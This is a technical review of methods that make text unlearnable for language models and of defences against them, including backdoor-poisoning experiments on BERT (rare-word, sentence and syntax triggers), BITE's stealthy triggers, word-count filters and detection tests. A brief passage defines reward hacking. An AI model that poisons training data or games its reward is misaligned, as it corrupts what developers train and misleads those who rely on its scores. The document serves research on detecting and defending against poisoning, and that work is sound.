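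Rewarding damage alone had almost no effect. The resulting text had little connection to the original questions, yet a model trained on it still scored 89.6% on ARC-Challenge. The model could presumably still learn the form of the answers and rely on its existing knowledge for the rest. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the limits on meaning and style prevent reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A higher loss after one training step on a few examples evidently doesn't reliably indicate lasting damage.

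### Paraphrasing and dilution

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a trainer could undo the protection by paraphrasing the text, changing it to lower case, stripping extra spaces, removing punctuation, or using adversarial training. Adversarial training recovered the most accuracy and removing punctuation recovered the least, but none of these methods restored normal performance.

The dilution results are much more surprising. The researchers replaced most of the protected questions in a set of 1,000 training examples with clean ones from similar datasets. When only 20% of the examples were protected, accuracy still fell from 91.2% to 40.8% on ARC-Challenge and from 62.7% to 32.0% on MedQA. Clean questions from the same dataset gave similar results, with accuracy on MedQA falling from 63.9% to 31.3%.

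With label hints on SST-2, a model learned the task from the 5% of reviews that had no hint, whereas in the TextCloak test, 800 clean questions were not enough to preserve the ability that Qwen3-8B had before training. The damage also didn't increase steadily with the share of protected text. ARC-Challenge accuracy partly recovered at intermediate shares and then fell again, and MedQA accuracy was about 10 points lower with the 20% mixtures than with full protection in the main experiment.

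The researchers take this as a sign of strong protection, which would also make the method an effective tool for sabotage. But a result this far from the usual pattern needs an explanation, and the accuracy figures don't distinguish wrong answers from correct answers given in an unexpected form.

### Disclaimer Injection

Zhang and Sun (2026) describe a simpler method in *Rendering Data Unlearnable by Exploiting LLM Alignment Mechanisms*. It puts a warning-like sentence before each training question and leaves the question and answer unchanged. In their example, a product-safety warning comes before a question about what happens if you rub an old lamp. A language model writes a pool of such sentences, and the program picks one at random for each question.

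The method relies on safety training, which teaches models to refuse dangerous requests. Zhang and Sun trained a small classifier on a model's internal activations and found that it could tell hazardous requests from ordinary ones with over 90% accuracy. They propose that warnings make a model treat an ordinary question as a safety matter, which interferes with learning the task. The classifier result doesn't establish this, because it compared dangerous requests with harmless ones, and a harmless question with a warning in front may produce quite different activations from a dangerous request.

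They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four question-answering datasets, then used GPT-5.1 to judge whether its answers agreed with the reference answers.

| Dataset | Judged accuracy, clean training | Judged accuracy, warnings added | Points lost | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.39% | 38.41% | 24.98 | 39.4% |
| TruthfulQA | 60.97% | 41.46% | 19.51 | 32.0% |
| FreshQA | 39.68% | 4.01% | 35.67 | 89.9% |
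| SimpleQuestions | 55.30% | 26.53% | 28.77 | 52.0% |

The last column is a recalculation. The paper reports a 65% drop on HotpotQA, but the fall from 63.39 to 38.41 is 39%; 65% is how much higher the first figure is than the second. The paper also reports a drop of over 8.7 times on FreshQA, where accuracy fell by 90%.

These effects are large, but Zhang and Sun compare their method only with BAE and Seq2Sick, which other researchers designed to fool models that have already been trained. They didn't test RegText, error-minimizing substitutions or ordinary sentences of the same length, which are the most relevant comparisons here. They also don't report accuracy before fine-tuning, so we can't tell from the table whether the warnings harmed the model or merely kept it from improving.

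There is also some doubt about which sentences produced the results. The January preprint by Zhang and Sun has the same results in its main table as the conference version, but it describes the generated sentences differently. Its example, about making acid rain, resembles a dangerous request more than a disclaimer.

One experiment tested whether the effect survives rewriting by having a language model paraphrase every training example while preserving its meaning. This changed the results by less than 3%. But a faithful paraphrase keeps the warning, so a better test would instruct the model to delete anything unrelated to the question.

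### What the layer analysis shows

Zhang and Sun also looked for the effect inside the model. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the model's prediction for the next token changed:

$$\xi(l,t;x) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, p^{(-l)}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $p^{(-l)}$ is the prediction without layer $l$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. A value near zero means the layer hardly matters for that token.

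Some layers that hardly mattered after clean training became important after training with warnings. When the researchers copied these layers into the cleanly trained model, it also began to fail on the task, but its answers to unrelated questions stayed largely the same.

The swap shows that these layers contain much of what went wrong, but not that they are related to safety. Copying the layers that changed most could transfer almost any learned difference. A stronger case would require showing that the same layers control refusals.

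Two of the paper's results are hard to reconcile with the safety explanation. Warnings also worked on the base version of Llama-3-8B, which had no safety training when it learned from the protected text. After later safety training, its accuracy on TruthfulQA was 29.14%, compared with 56.51% without the warnings. This drop was larger than the one for the version that already had safety training.

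In the paper's example, both models were asked where the film *Torpedo Bay* was made. The cleanly trained model replied "Italy and France", while the model trained with warnings didn't refuse but wrote a false sentence about the film's date and director. A chat model that had never learned the dataset's short style might answer the same way.

### Protecting text from memorisation

Language models also train on plain text with no separate question and answer, learning to predict each word from the words before it. *ExpShield* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this setting. It is designed to keep a model from memorising one person's text, so that nobody can later extract the text or show that it was in the training data. Unlike the methods above, it isn't meant to lower the model's general performance.

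They measure a text's exposure by how easily a model predicts it compared with other texts. If a share $q$ of texts are at least as easy to predict, the exposure is $-\ln q$. The damage done by training is then

$$\text{exploitation} = \ln\frac{q_{\text{without}}}{q_{\text{with}}}$$

where $q_{\text{with}}$ comes from a model trained on the text and $q_{\text{without}}$ from one that never saw it. If training moves a text from the easiest 50% to the easiest 1%, its exploitation is $\ln 50$, or about 3.9. Perfect protection gives zero or less.

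Liu and colleagues propose that models memorise a text mainly through its least predictable tokens. When they deleted the hardest 40% of tokens, an attack that tries to identify training texts fell almost to chance, with an AUC of 0.56. When they deleted a random 40%, the AUC was 0.68. AUC is the probability that the attack ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5.

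The most effective version of the method splits the hard words with invisible characters, because an owner can't delete words from a page that people need to read. A zero-width space inside "language" doesn't change how the word looks, but GPT-2 splits it into four tokens instead of one. In a severe test, the researchers first prepared GPT-2 to memorise as much as possible. The strongest attack had an AUC of 0.95 on unprotected medical texts and 0.55 on protected ones, where the insertions could equal the text's original length. For Llama-2-7B, the AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.63.

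ExpShield isn't designed to make data unlearnable, but it nearly does so when it protects every text. With 10% of the texts protected, the model's perplexity on other texts (a measure of how poorly it predicts them) rose by 0.79, compared with 0.54 when the researchers removed those texts instead. With all of them protected, the model could end up worse than before fine-tuning. Training loss fell to 2.35 with 80% protected, compared with 3.56 without protection, because the model quickly learned the pattern of inserted characters. But its loss on the original versions of the protected texts stayed high, at 4.02.

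One variant comes close to adding a shortcut for the next word. It chooses insertions that make the following hard word easy to predict, so that the model learns to rely on the insertion instead of the real context. This lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.78. However, insertions chosen to make both themselves and the following words harder to predict lowered it almost as much, to 0.79, so shortcuts can't be the only way insertions lower the AUC.

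### Are these effects shortcuts?

A shortcut has to predict the label, but the program in Disclaimer Injection chooses its warnings without looking at the answer, so they can't act as one. TextCloak's cues might carry some information about the answer, but nobody has measured it. Poor accuracy on clean questions could have two other explanations.

The model may learn the task but use what it learned only when the alteration is present. Riché and Warncke (2026) call this conditionalization in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. They found that training with a fixed, arbitrary prompt can keep a learned behaviour from appearing when the prompt is absent. *Inoculation Prompting* likewise suggests that models may learn to show a trait only when a trigger is present. Alternatively, training on the altered text may damage the model's ability whether or not the input is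 altered.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers can alter the test questions in the same way as the training questions.

| Explanation | Accuracy on clean test questions | Accuracy on altered test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Low | High if the alteration points to the right answer |
| Conditionalization | About the same as before training | About the same as after clean training |
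| General damage | Low | Low |

The swap test used on images distinguishes the first two, because a model that only needs some alteration to be present will still answer correctly when the alteration points to a wrong answer.

*CUDA* (2023) carried out both steps on images, using a different blur for each class. A network trained on the blurred images scored 21.34% on clean test images and 99.91% on test images with their own class's blur. Exchanging the blurs between classes reduced accuracy to 2.53%, which shows that the network was using the blur to choose the class.

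Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Zhang and Sun report such a test. Conditionalization is the most plausible guess for Disclaimer Injection, because the warnings carry no information about the answers and the *Torpedo Bay* reply looks as if the model reverted to its earlier behaviour. The warnings do vary, and Riché and Warncke found that rephrasing a training prompt in many ways weakens conditionalization. But the warnings share a style and a position, which may be enough for a model to treat them as a group.

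TextCloak's results are harder to explain. Conditionalization can't explain why accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 78.7% before training to 37.7% afterwards, since a model that ignored its new training would stay near 78.7%. A shortcut could explain that fall but not the dilution results, because 800 clean questions should have taught the model to answer without the shortcut. General damage could explain both, but it is unclear what in such fluent text could cause it. Testing these explanations would be quick, as the trained rewriter could alter all 1,172 ARC-Challenge test questions in about two and a half minutes.

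For ExpShield, there is indirect evidence that the model's memory of the text depends on the alteration. Liu and colleagues found that an owner could use the insertions as a watermark to prove that a model had trained on the text. Detecting the watermark requires querying the model with the exact inserted characters rather than ordinary language. A company that filters invisible characters out of its users' prompts would therefore keep the memorised text from appearing in the model's output.

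If accuracy returns when the warnings are restored, the model has learned from the data, and a trainer could recover the benefit by automatically placing a warning before every user's question. Zhang and colleagues call protection shallow when small changes to a model's parameters can bring back the hidden knowledge, and adding a sentence to the prompt would be even easier than changing parameters.

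## Detecting and removing the shortcut

A model learns to rely on a planted word only if the word appears with the same label in many texts. That pattern also makes the word easy to find, because the trainer has both the texts and their labels. A trainer can look for RegText's words with the same kind of count that Java and colleagues used to choose them.

Shortcut words have unusually high z-statistics, which measure the evidence that a word and a label are linked. RegText puts "boll" into about 11,000 of the 11,250 negative reviews in its IMDb training data, which gives the word a z-statistic of about 105. By comparison, if "boring", a word that expresses a real opinion, appeared in 1,500 reviews and 80% of them were negative, its z-statistic would be about 23.

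### Filtering by word counts

A filter based on these counts has four steps:

1. For each word, count the texts with each label that contain it.
2. Calculate a z-statistic for each pair of word and label, and rank the pairs.
3. Set a cut-off, then delete or mask the words above it, or discard the texts that contain them.
4. Train a new model on what remains.

*Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested such a filter on backdoors. The researchers added a trigger to 20% of the training texts, gave those texts the attacker's chosen label, and fine-tuned BERT on the result. The trigger was a few rare words, a fixed sentence, or a fixed sentence structure imposed by paraphrasing.

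Their filter discards every text that contains a word whose z-statistic is at least 18 standard deviations from the vocabulary average. A companion filter does the same for paths through each sentence's parse tree, such as the path from the whole sentence down through a noun phrase to an adverb. The table shows results for the two filters together. Attack success is the share of triggered test texts that receive the attacker's label. The last column gives this share for a model trained on clean data, as a rough lower limit.

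| Dataset and trigger | Poisoned texts missed | Clean texts discarded | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, filter | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, rare words | 0% | 16.7% | 100% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| SST-2, fixed sentence | 0% | 25.3% | 100% | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| SST-2, sentence structure | 0.5% | 26.5% | 95.9% | 29.7% | 16.9% |
| AG-News, rare words | 0% | 37.6% | 99.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
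| AG-News, fixed sentence | 0% | 16.6% | 99.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| AG-News, sentence structure | 7.2% | 32.1% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 4.1% |

The filters removed the backdoor almost completely when the trigger was inserted words. Accuracy on clean test data stayed within 0.7 points of its level without the filters. In the rare-word cases, the grammar filter was responsible for most of the clean texts discarded by mistake. On SST-2, the word filter alone found every text with rare words and discarded no clean ones.

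### What carries over from backdoors

*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) suggests that defences against backdoors could also work against accidental shortcuts, and vice versa. Unlearnable text falls between backdoors and accidental shortcuts, and only some of the results for backdoors apply to it.

The counting step should work at least as well on label hints. A hint appears in every text of its class, so it is even more strongly linked to the label than a trigger in a fifth of the data. The trainer has to delete the hints rather than discard the texts that contain them, because hardly any texts would be left. Deleting the words that RegText added restores the original text exactly, since RegText only adds words. Deletion can't restore a word that an error-minimizing substitution replaced.

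Masking replaces each suspicious word with a neutral symbol, but that symbol can become a new label hint. If only one class contained a planted word, as in the experiment with "a" in World articles, the symbol would also appear only in that class.

Filters can miss far more of the altered texts in an unlearnable dataset than in a backdoored one and still work. On AG-News, the filters missed 7.2% of the texts with a planted sentence structure, and the backdoor worked almost as well as before. He and colleagues conclude that poisoning 2% of the training data can be enough for a backdoor. In an unlearnable dataset, however, every text that loses its label hint becomes a clean example. Since BERT could learn SST-2 from only 5% of the reviews, even a filter that missed most of the hints could make the dataset learnable.

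Methods that look for unusual texts are less promising. Some of the defences He and colleagues compared look for poisoned texts as outliers in a model's internal representations, but altered texts aren't outliers when an owner has altered the whole dataset. Another method, ONION, uses a language model to delete words that don't fit their context, which could include stray words such as "piston". On SST-2, however, the rare-word backdoor still had a 100% success rate against ONION.

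### Spreading the shortcut over more words

An owner can lower each planted word's z-statistic by planting more words. If 22 planted words shared the 11,250 negative IMDb reviews equally, each would appear in about 511 reviews and have a z-statistic of 22.6, just below that of "boring" in the earlier example. Ranking by the z-statistic would no longer separate them from genuine words. But all their appearances would still be in one class, compared with 80% for "boring", so the trainer should also check what share of each word's appearances is in a single class.

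Weakening the link between the words and the label makes the words harder to detect. *BITE* (Gupta, Yan and Ren, 2022) did this with a backdoor made of common words. The method uses a language model to suggest words that fit naturally into texts with the target label, as additions or replacements. It then picks the word whose z-statistic these edits could raise the most, makes all the edits that introduce it, and repeats with another word. On SST-2, the triggers included "just", "really", "and" and "even". The labels stay correct, as they do in unlearnable text.

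When only 1% of the SST-2 training texts were altered, the attack succeeded 62.8% of the time, about twice as often as an attack based on sentence structure. Accuracy on clean test data was 91.8%, no lower than normal.

The same paper introduces a defence, DeBITE, which deletes every word with a z-statistic above 3 from the training texts. With 5% of the texts altered, it reduced the attack's success rate only from 66.2% to 56.7%. A defence that looks for unusual internal representations had no effect. Gupta and colleagues suggest that poisoned texts have such unusual representations only when their labels are wrong, which is another reason to doubt that such methods would work on unlearnable text.

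DeBITE helped so little because each trigger word can be only weakly linked to the label. Suppose "just" appears in 400 reviews, half of them positive, and the attacker adds it to 60 more positive ones. It now appears in 460 reviews, 260 of them positive, which gives a z-statistic of only 2.8. The attacker can combine many such weak links by putting several triggers into one test sentence.

Unlearnable text has to do more, since the planted words must predict the label well enough to displace the meaning in nearly every training text. If 60% of a word's appearances are in one of two balanced classes, seeing the word multiplies the odds of that class by 1.5. The word points to the right class 60% of the time and to the wrong one 40% of the time, so on average it adds

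$$(0.6 - 0.4)\ln 1.5 \approx 0.081$$

to the log-odds of the correct label. A confidence of 99% requires log-odds of about 4.6, or 57 such words if each provides independent evidence. The average AG-News article has 43 words in total. An owner who hides the shortcut by weakening each link would therefore have to rewrite most of the text.

### The cost of deleting genuine words

Java and colleagues list "boring" among the genuine words, meaning those that are relevant to the task. But "boring" would also rank high in any count of words by label, so a strict filter removes some of the vocabulary the model is supposed to learn.

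These defenses reduced accuracy only slightly in tests. DeBITE lowered clean accuracy on SST-2 by 0.9 points, from 91.7% to 90.8%. When He and colleagues applied their filters to unpoisoned training data, accuracy fell by 0.4 points on SST-2 and 0.7 points on AG-News. Both groups used BERT, which learns the meaning of words like "boring" during pretraining. An LSTM trained from random parameters would probably lose more accuracy.

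A fixed cut-off also becomes stricter as a dataset grows, because a word's z-statistic rises with its number of appearances. The SST-2 training set used for DeBITE has only 6,920 sentences. In a larger dataset, a word that appears in 10,000 texts would reach a z-statistic of 3 with just 51.5% of those texts in one class. Deleting every word above 3 would then remove much of the language.

The trainer can avoid this by comparing the data with similar text from elsewhere. "Boring" should be about as common in other film reviews, whereas a word that appears in nearly half of one collection and almost nowhere else is suspicious. The comparison needs no labels, so any large set of reviews would do. Comparing word frequencies works less well for common words, such as the "a" that Li and colleagues inserted into World articles. To find that hint, the trainer would have to count pairs of neighbouring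 words or how often each word appears in each position.

### Rewriting the text

A trainer can try to remove planted words without searching for them by rewriting the whole dataset. Java and colleagues tested a simple version of this on the Polarity data. They replaced random words with synonyms suggested by BERT, introduced spelling mistakes, and added or substituted words with similar embeddings. They then fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1.

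| Training data | Gain over zero-shot accuracy, no rewriting | Gain with rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 31.3 points | 29.4 points |
| RegText | 12.5 points | 18.5 points |

Rewriting reduced the gap between clean and altered data from 18.8 points to 10.9, removing about two-fifths of the protection. It also lowered performance on clean data by about 2 points.

RegText probably withstood the edits because it plants several words in each text. If each word has a 30% chance of being replaced, at least one of three planted words will remain in 97% of texts. The same edits would remove a single label hint from 30% of texts, far more than the 5% that BERT needed to learn SST-2.

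The replacement synonyms also have to vary. Replacing "lovely" with "charming" throughout the data would leave the shortcut in place, because "charming" would then correlate with the same label.

Paraphrasing a whole text with a language model should remove more, since a model restating a sports report is unlikely to keep a stray "piston". Back-translation, which translates a text into another language and back, may remove less because translators usually copy names, so "karzai" and "boll" could easily survive. The RegText experiment covers only changes to individual words. Paraphrasing failed to undo the methods of Zhao and colleagues and of Zhang and Sun, but neither method depends on words chosen to match a label.

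Java and colleagues also tried to correct the model after training by putting clean examples in its prompt. Without fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 scored 33.6% with no examples, 58.8% with four and 60.4% with eight. After fine-tuning on RegText data, its score fell from 42.3% with four examples to 36.2% with eight.

This result is hard to attribute to the planted words, because fine-tuning on single questions may itself make a model worse at using a prompt that contains several. The experiment also needed a comparison with a model fine-tuned on clean data and given the same examples.

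### Debiased training

The trainer can leave the data unchanged and change how the model learns from it. In debiased training, a weak model first learns the suspected shortcut. The main model then learns to correct the weak model's errors, and the trainer discards the weak model after training. He, Zha and Wang proposed such a method in 2019 for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence implies another.

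Li and colleagues reply that the trainer needs a hypothesis about the shortcut to build the weak model. In natural language inference, researchers already knew that models relied on the words the two sentences shared. A trainer who collects reviews from the internet has no such hypothesis. Li and colleagues add that these methods don't identify the planted symbol.

The first objection is only partly convincing, because a word count can supply the hypothesis automatically. But there is a more basic problem when every text carries a hint. Suppose the weak model adds a fixed amount $b$ to the margin in the earlier two-feature example:

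$$m = b + 2w_h + 0.5w_m$$

The gradient for the hint's weight $w_h$ is still four times the gradient for the meaning's weight $w_m$. The weak model slows the main model's learning but doesn't change what it learns. If $b$ is 4.6, the weak model gives the correct label a probability of 99%, which leaves almost no error for the main model to correct.

The method works better when some texts are clean. Suppose the weak model is 99% sure of the correct label on the 90% of texts with hints and only 50% sure on the rest. A text's influence on training is proportional to the probability of the wrong label, so the clean texts' share of the total is

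$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 85\%$$

The main model then learns mostly from clean text. But ordinary training already overcomes label hints in that situation, so the trainer has the least need for debiased training in the cases where it helps most. If word counts have already revealed the planted word, deleting that word is simpler and also works at full coverage.

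Dang and colleagues developed a training method for images that doesn't require knowing what the shortcut looks like. When they trained ResNet-18 on protected photographs, training and test accuracy rose together for about three epochs, then training accuracy jumped while test accuracy fell. They also found that a network learned more useful features when they fixed the layers nearest the input at values from a network trained on clean images than when they fixed the late layers this way.

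Dang and colleagues' method monitors how tightly the network's activations cluster by class, since an easy shortcut produces tight clusters very early. When the clusters become too tight, the method returns to a saved version of the network and lowers the learning rate, starting with the early layers. They report that this overcame all the leading methods for making images unlearnable. It may help less with text, because BERT starts with well-trained early layers and label hints still worked on it.

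### Detection with simple classifiers

The easiest way to detect altered images is to train a model too simple to recognise objects. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, did this with a linear model and a two-layer network. They treated a dataset as altered if the simple model correctly labelled more than 70% of the images it was trained on.

| Training images | CIFAR-10, linear | CIFAR-10, two layers | CIFAR-100, linear | CIFAR-100, two layers |
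|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 46.5% | 57.3% | 31.7% | 26.5% |
| Error-minimizing noise, per image | 99.99% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 83.9% |
| Error-maximizing noise | 82.5% | 97.5% | 37.4% | 83.3% |
| Noise designed to withstand adversarial training | 78.5% | 99.4% | 40.3% | 89.9% |

The linear model missed two kinds of noise on CIFAR-100, but the two-layer network detected everything in the table. Another test in the same paper shifts the brightness of every training image enough to make the objects hard to learn. If a network still does well on held-out images from the same dataset, it must be relying on the planted pattern. This test identified the altered datasets when at least 60% of the images carried noise.

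Zhu, Yu and Gao also prove that adding one random pattern per class makes a dataset linearly separable, provided the noise is strong enough or the images have enough pixels. With $N$ images, $C$ classes, $d$ pixel values per image and noise of size $\epsilon$, the probability is at least

$$1 - NC\left(2e^{-d\epsilon^2/18} + e^{-d/32}\right)$$

For CIFAR-10 with the usual noise of 8/255, this expression is far below zero, so it gives no guarantee. The noise would have to be about nine times as strong for the bound to be useful. In practice, a linear classifier built directly from the random patterns labelled 49,963 of the 50,000 altered images correctly.

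The 70% rule doesn't work for text, because a simple model that weighs individual words can classify ordinary film reviews well. A text version needs an even weaker model, such as a rule based on one word. In the IMDb example, calling a review negative if it contains "boring" and positive otherwise would be right for 54% of the reviews. The same rule with "boll" would be right for about 99%, far more than any single word in ordinary reviews should achieve.

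### Recovery through small weight changes

Another group of tests starts after training is complete. Zhang and colleagues took image networks that had trained on protected data and looked for nearby parameters with better accuracy on clean images. For a trained network with parameters $\theta$, the search solves

$$\min_{\theta'} \mathcal{L}(\theta') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\theta' - \theta\|_2 \le \eta$$

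where $\eta$ is the greatest distance the parameters may move. If a small $\eta$ is enough to restore accuracy, the network had probably learned something useful that the shortcut kept it from using. In the two-feature model, for example, correcting a slight bias in the hint feature could be enough.

Zhang and colleagues tested six kinds of image noise. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose substantially as they allowed larger changes. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, some methods had given little protection in the first place, so they only seemed to resist recovery. For example, a ResNet-18 trained on images with one altered pixel reached 56.9%, compared with 63.4% after clean training.

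The search needs some guidance about the right answers, so it could be teaching the network something new, but a further experiment by Zhang and colleagues makes this less likely. They trained networks on a protected class, then used gradient ascent or a similar method to make the networks forget it. The search restored accuracy on that class almost to the level of a network trained on clean images, and well above that of a network never trained on the class.

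Nearly all of this evidence comes from images. The exception is the Mistral model trained on RegText data, in which small parameter changes restored accuracy that unlearning had removed. That experiment didn't test whether the same changes could undo RegText's protection in a model that hadn't gone through unlearning.

### From words to syntax

Designers can keep word counts from revealing a shortcut by giving each class a different sentence structure. *Syntax-Oriented Shortcut* (*IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*, 2026) presents an algorithm that alters the syntax of text to prevent models from learning from it. For example, a data owner might begin every negative review with a subordinate clause ("When the film ends, nobody cares") and every positive one with the main clause. Replacing words with synonyms would leave this pattern intact.

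Experiments on backdoors suggest that a shortcut based on sentence structure would be harder to find than one based on words, but still detectable. A word filter can catch some planted structures because they bring certain words with them, such as "when" and "if". On SST-2, the word filter from He and colleagues missed only 1.2% of the texts with a planted structure, though it also discarded 26.5% of the clean ones. On AG-News, it missed 25.9% of the texts with a planted structure. Adding the grammar filter, which counts parse-tree paths, reduced this to 7.2%, because a structure that predicts the label shows up in those counts just as a planted word does in word counts.

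Even after finding the structure, a trainer can't delete it as easily as a word. The trainer could instead paraphrase every text into the same few structures, whatever its label. This could distort the text, but so can planting the structure. When Gupta and colleagues compared three kinds of poisoned SST-2 text, the version with a fixed sentence structure scored lowest for naturalness. Human raters also found that it preserved the original label less often than the other two.
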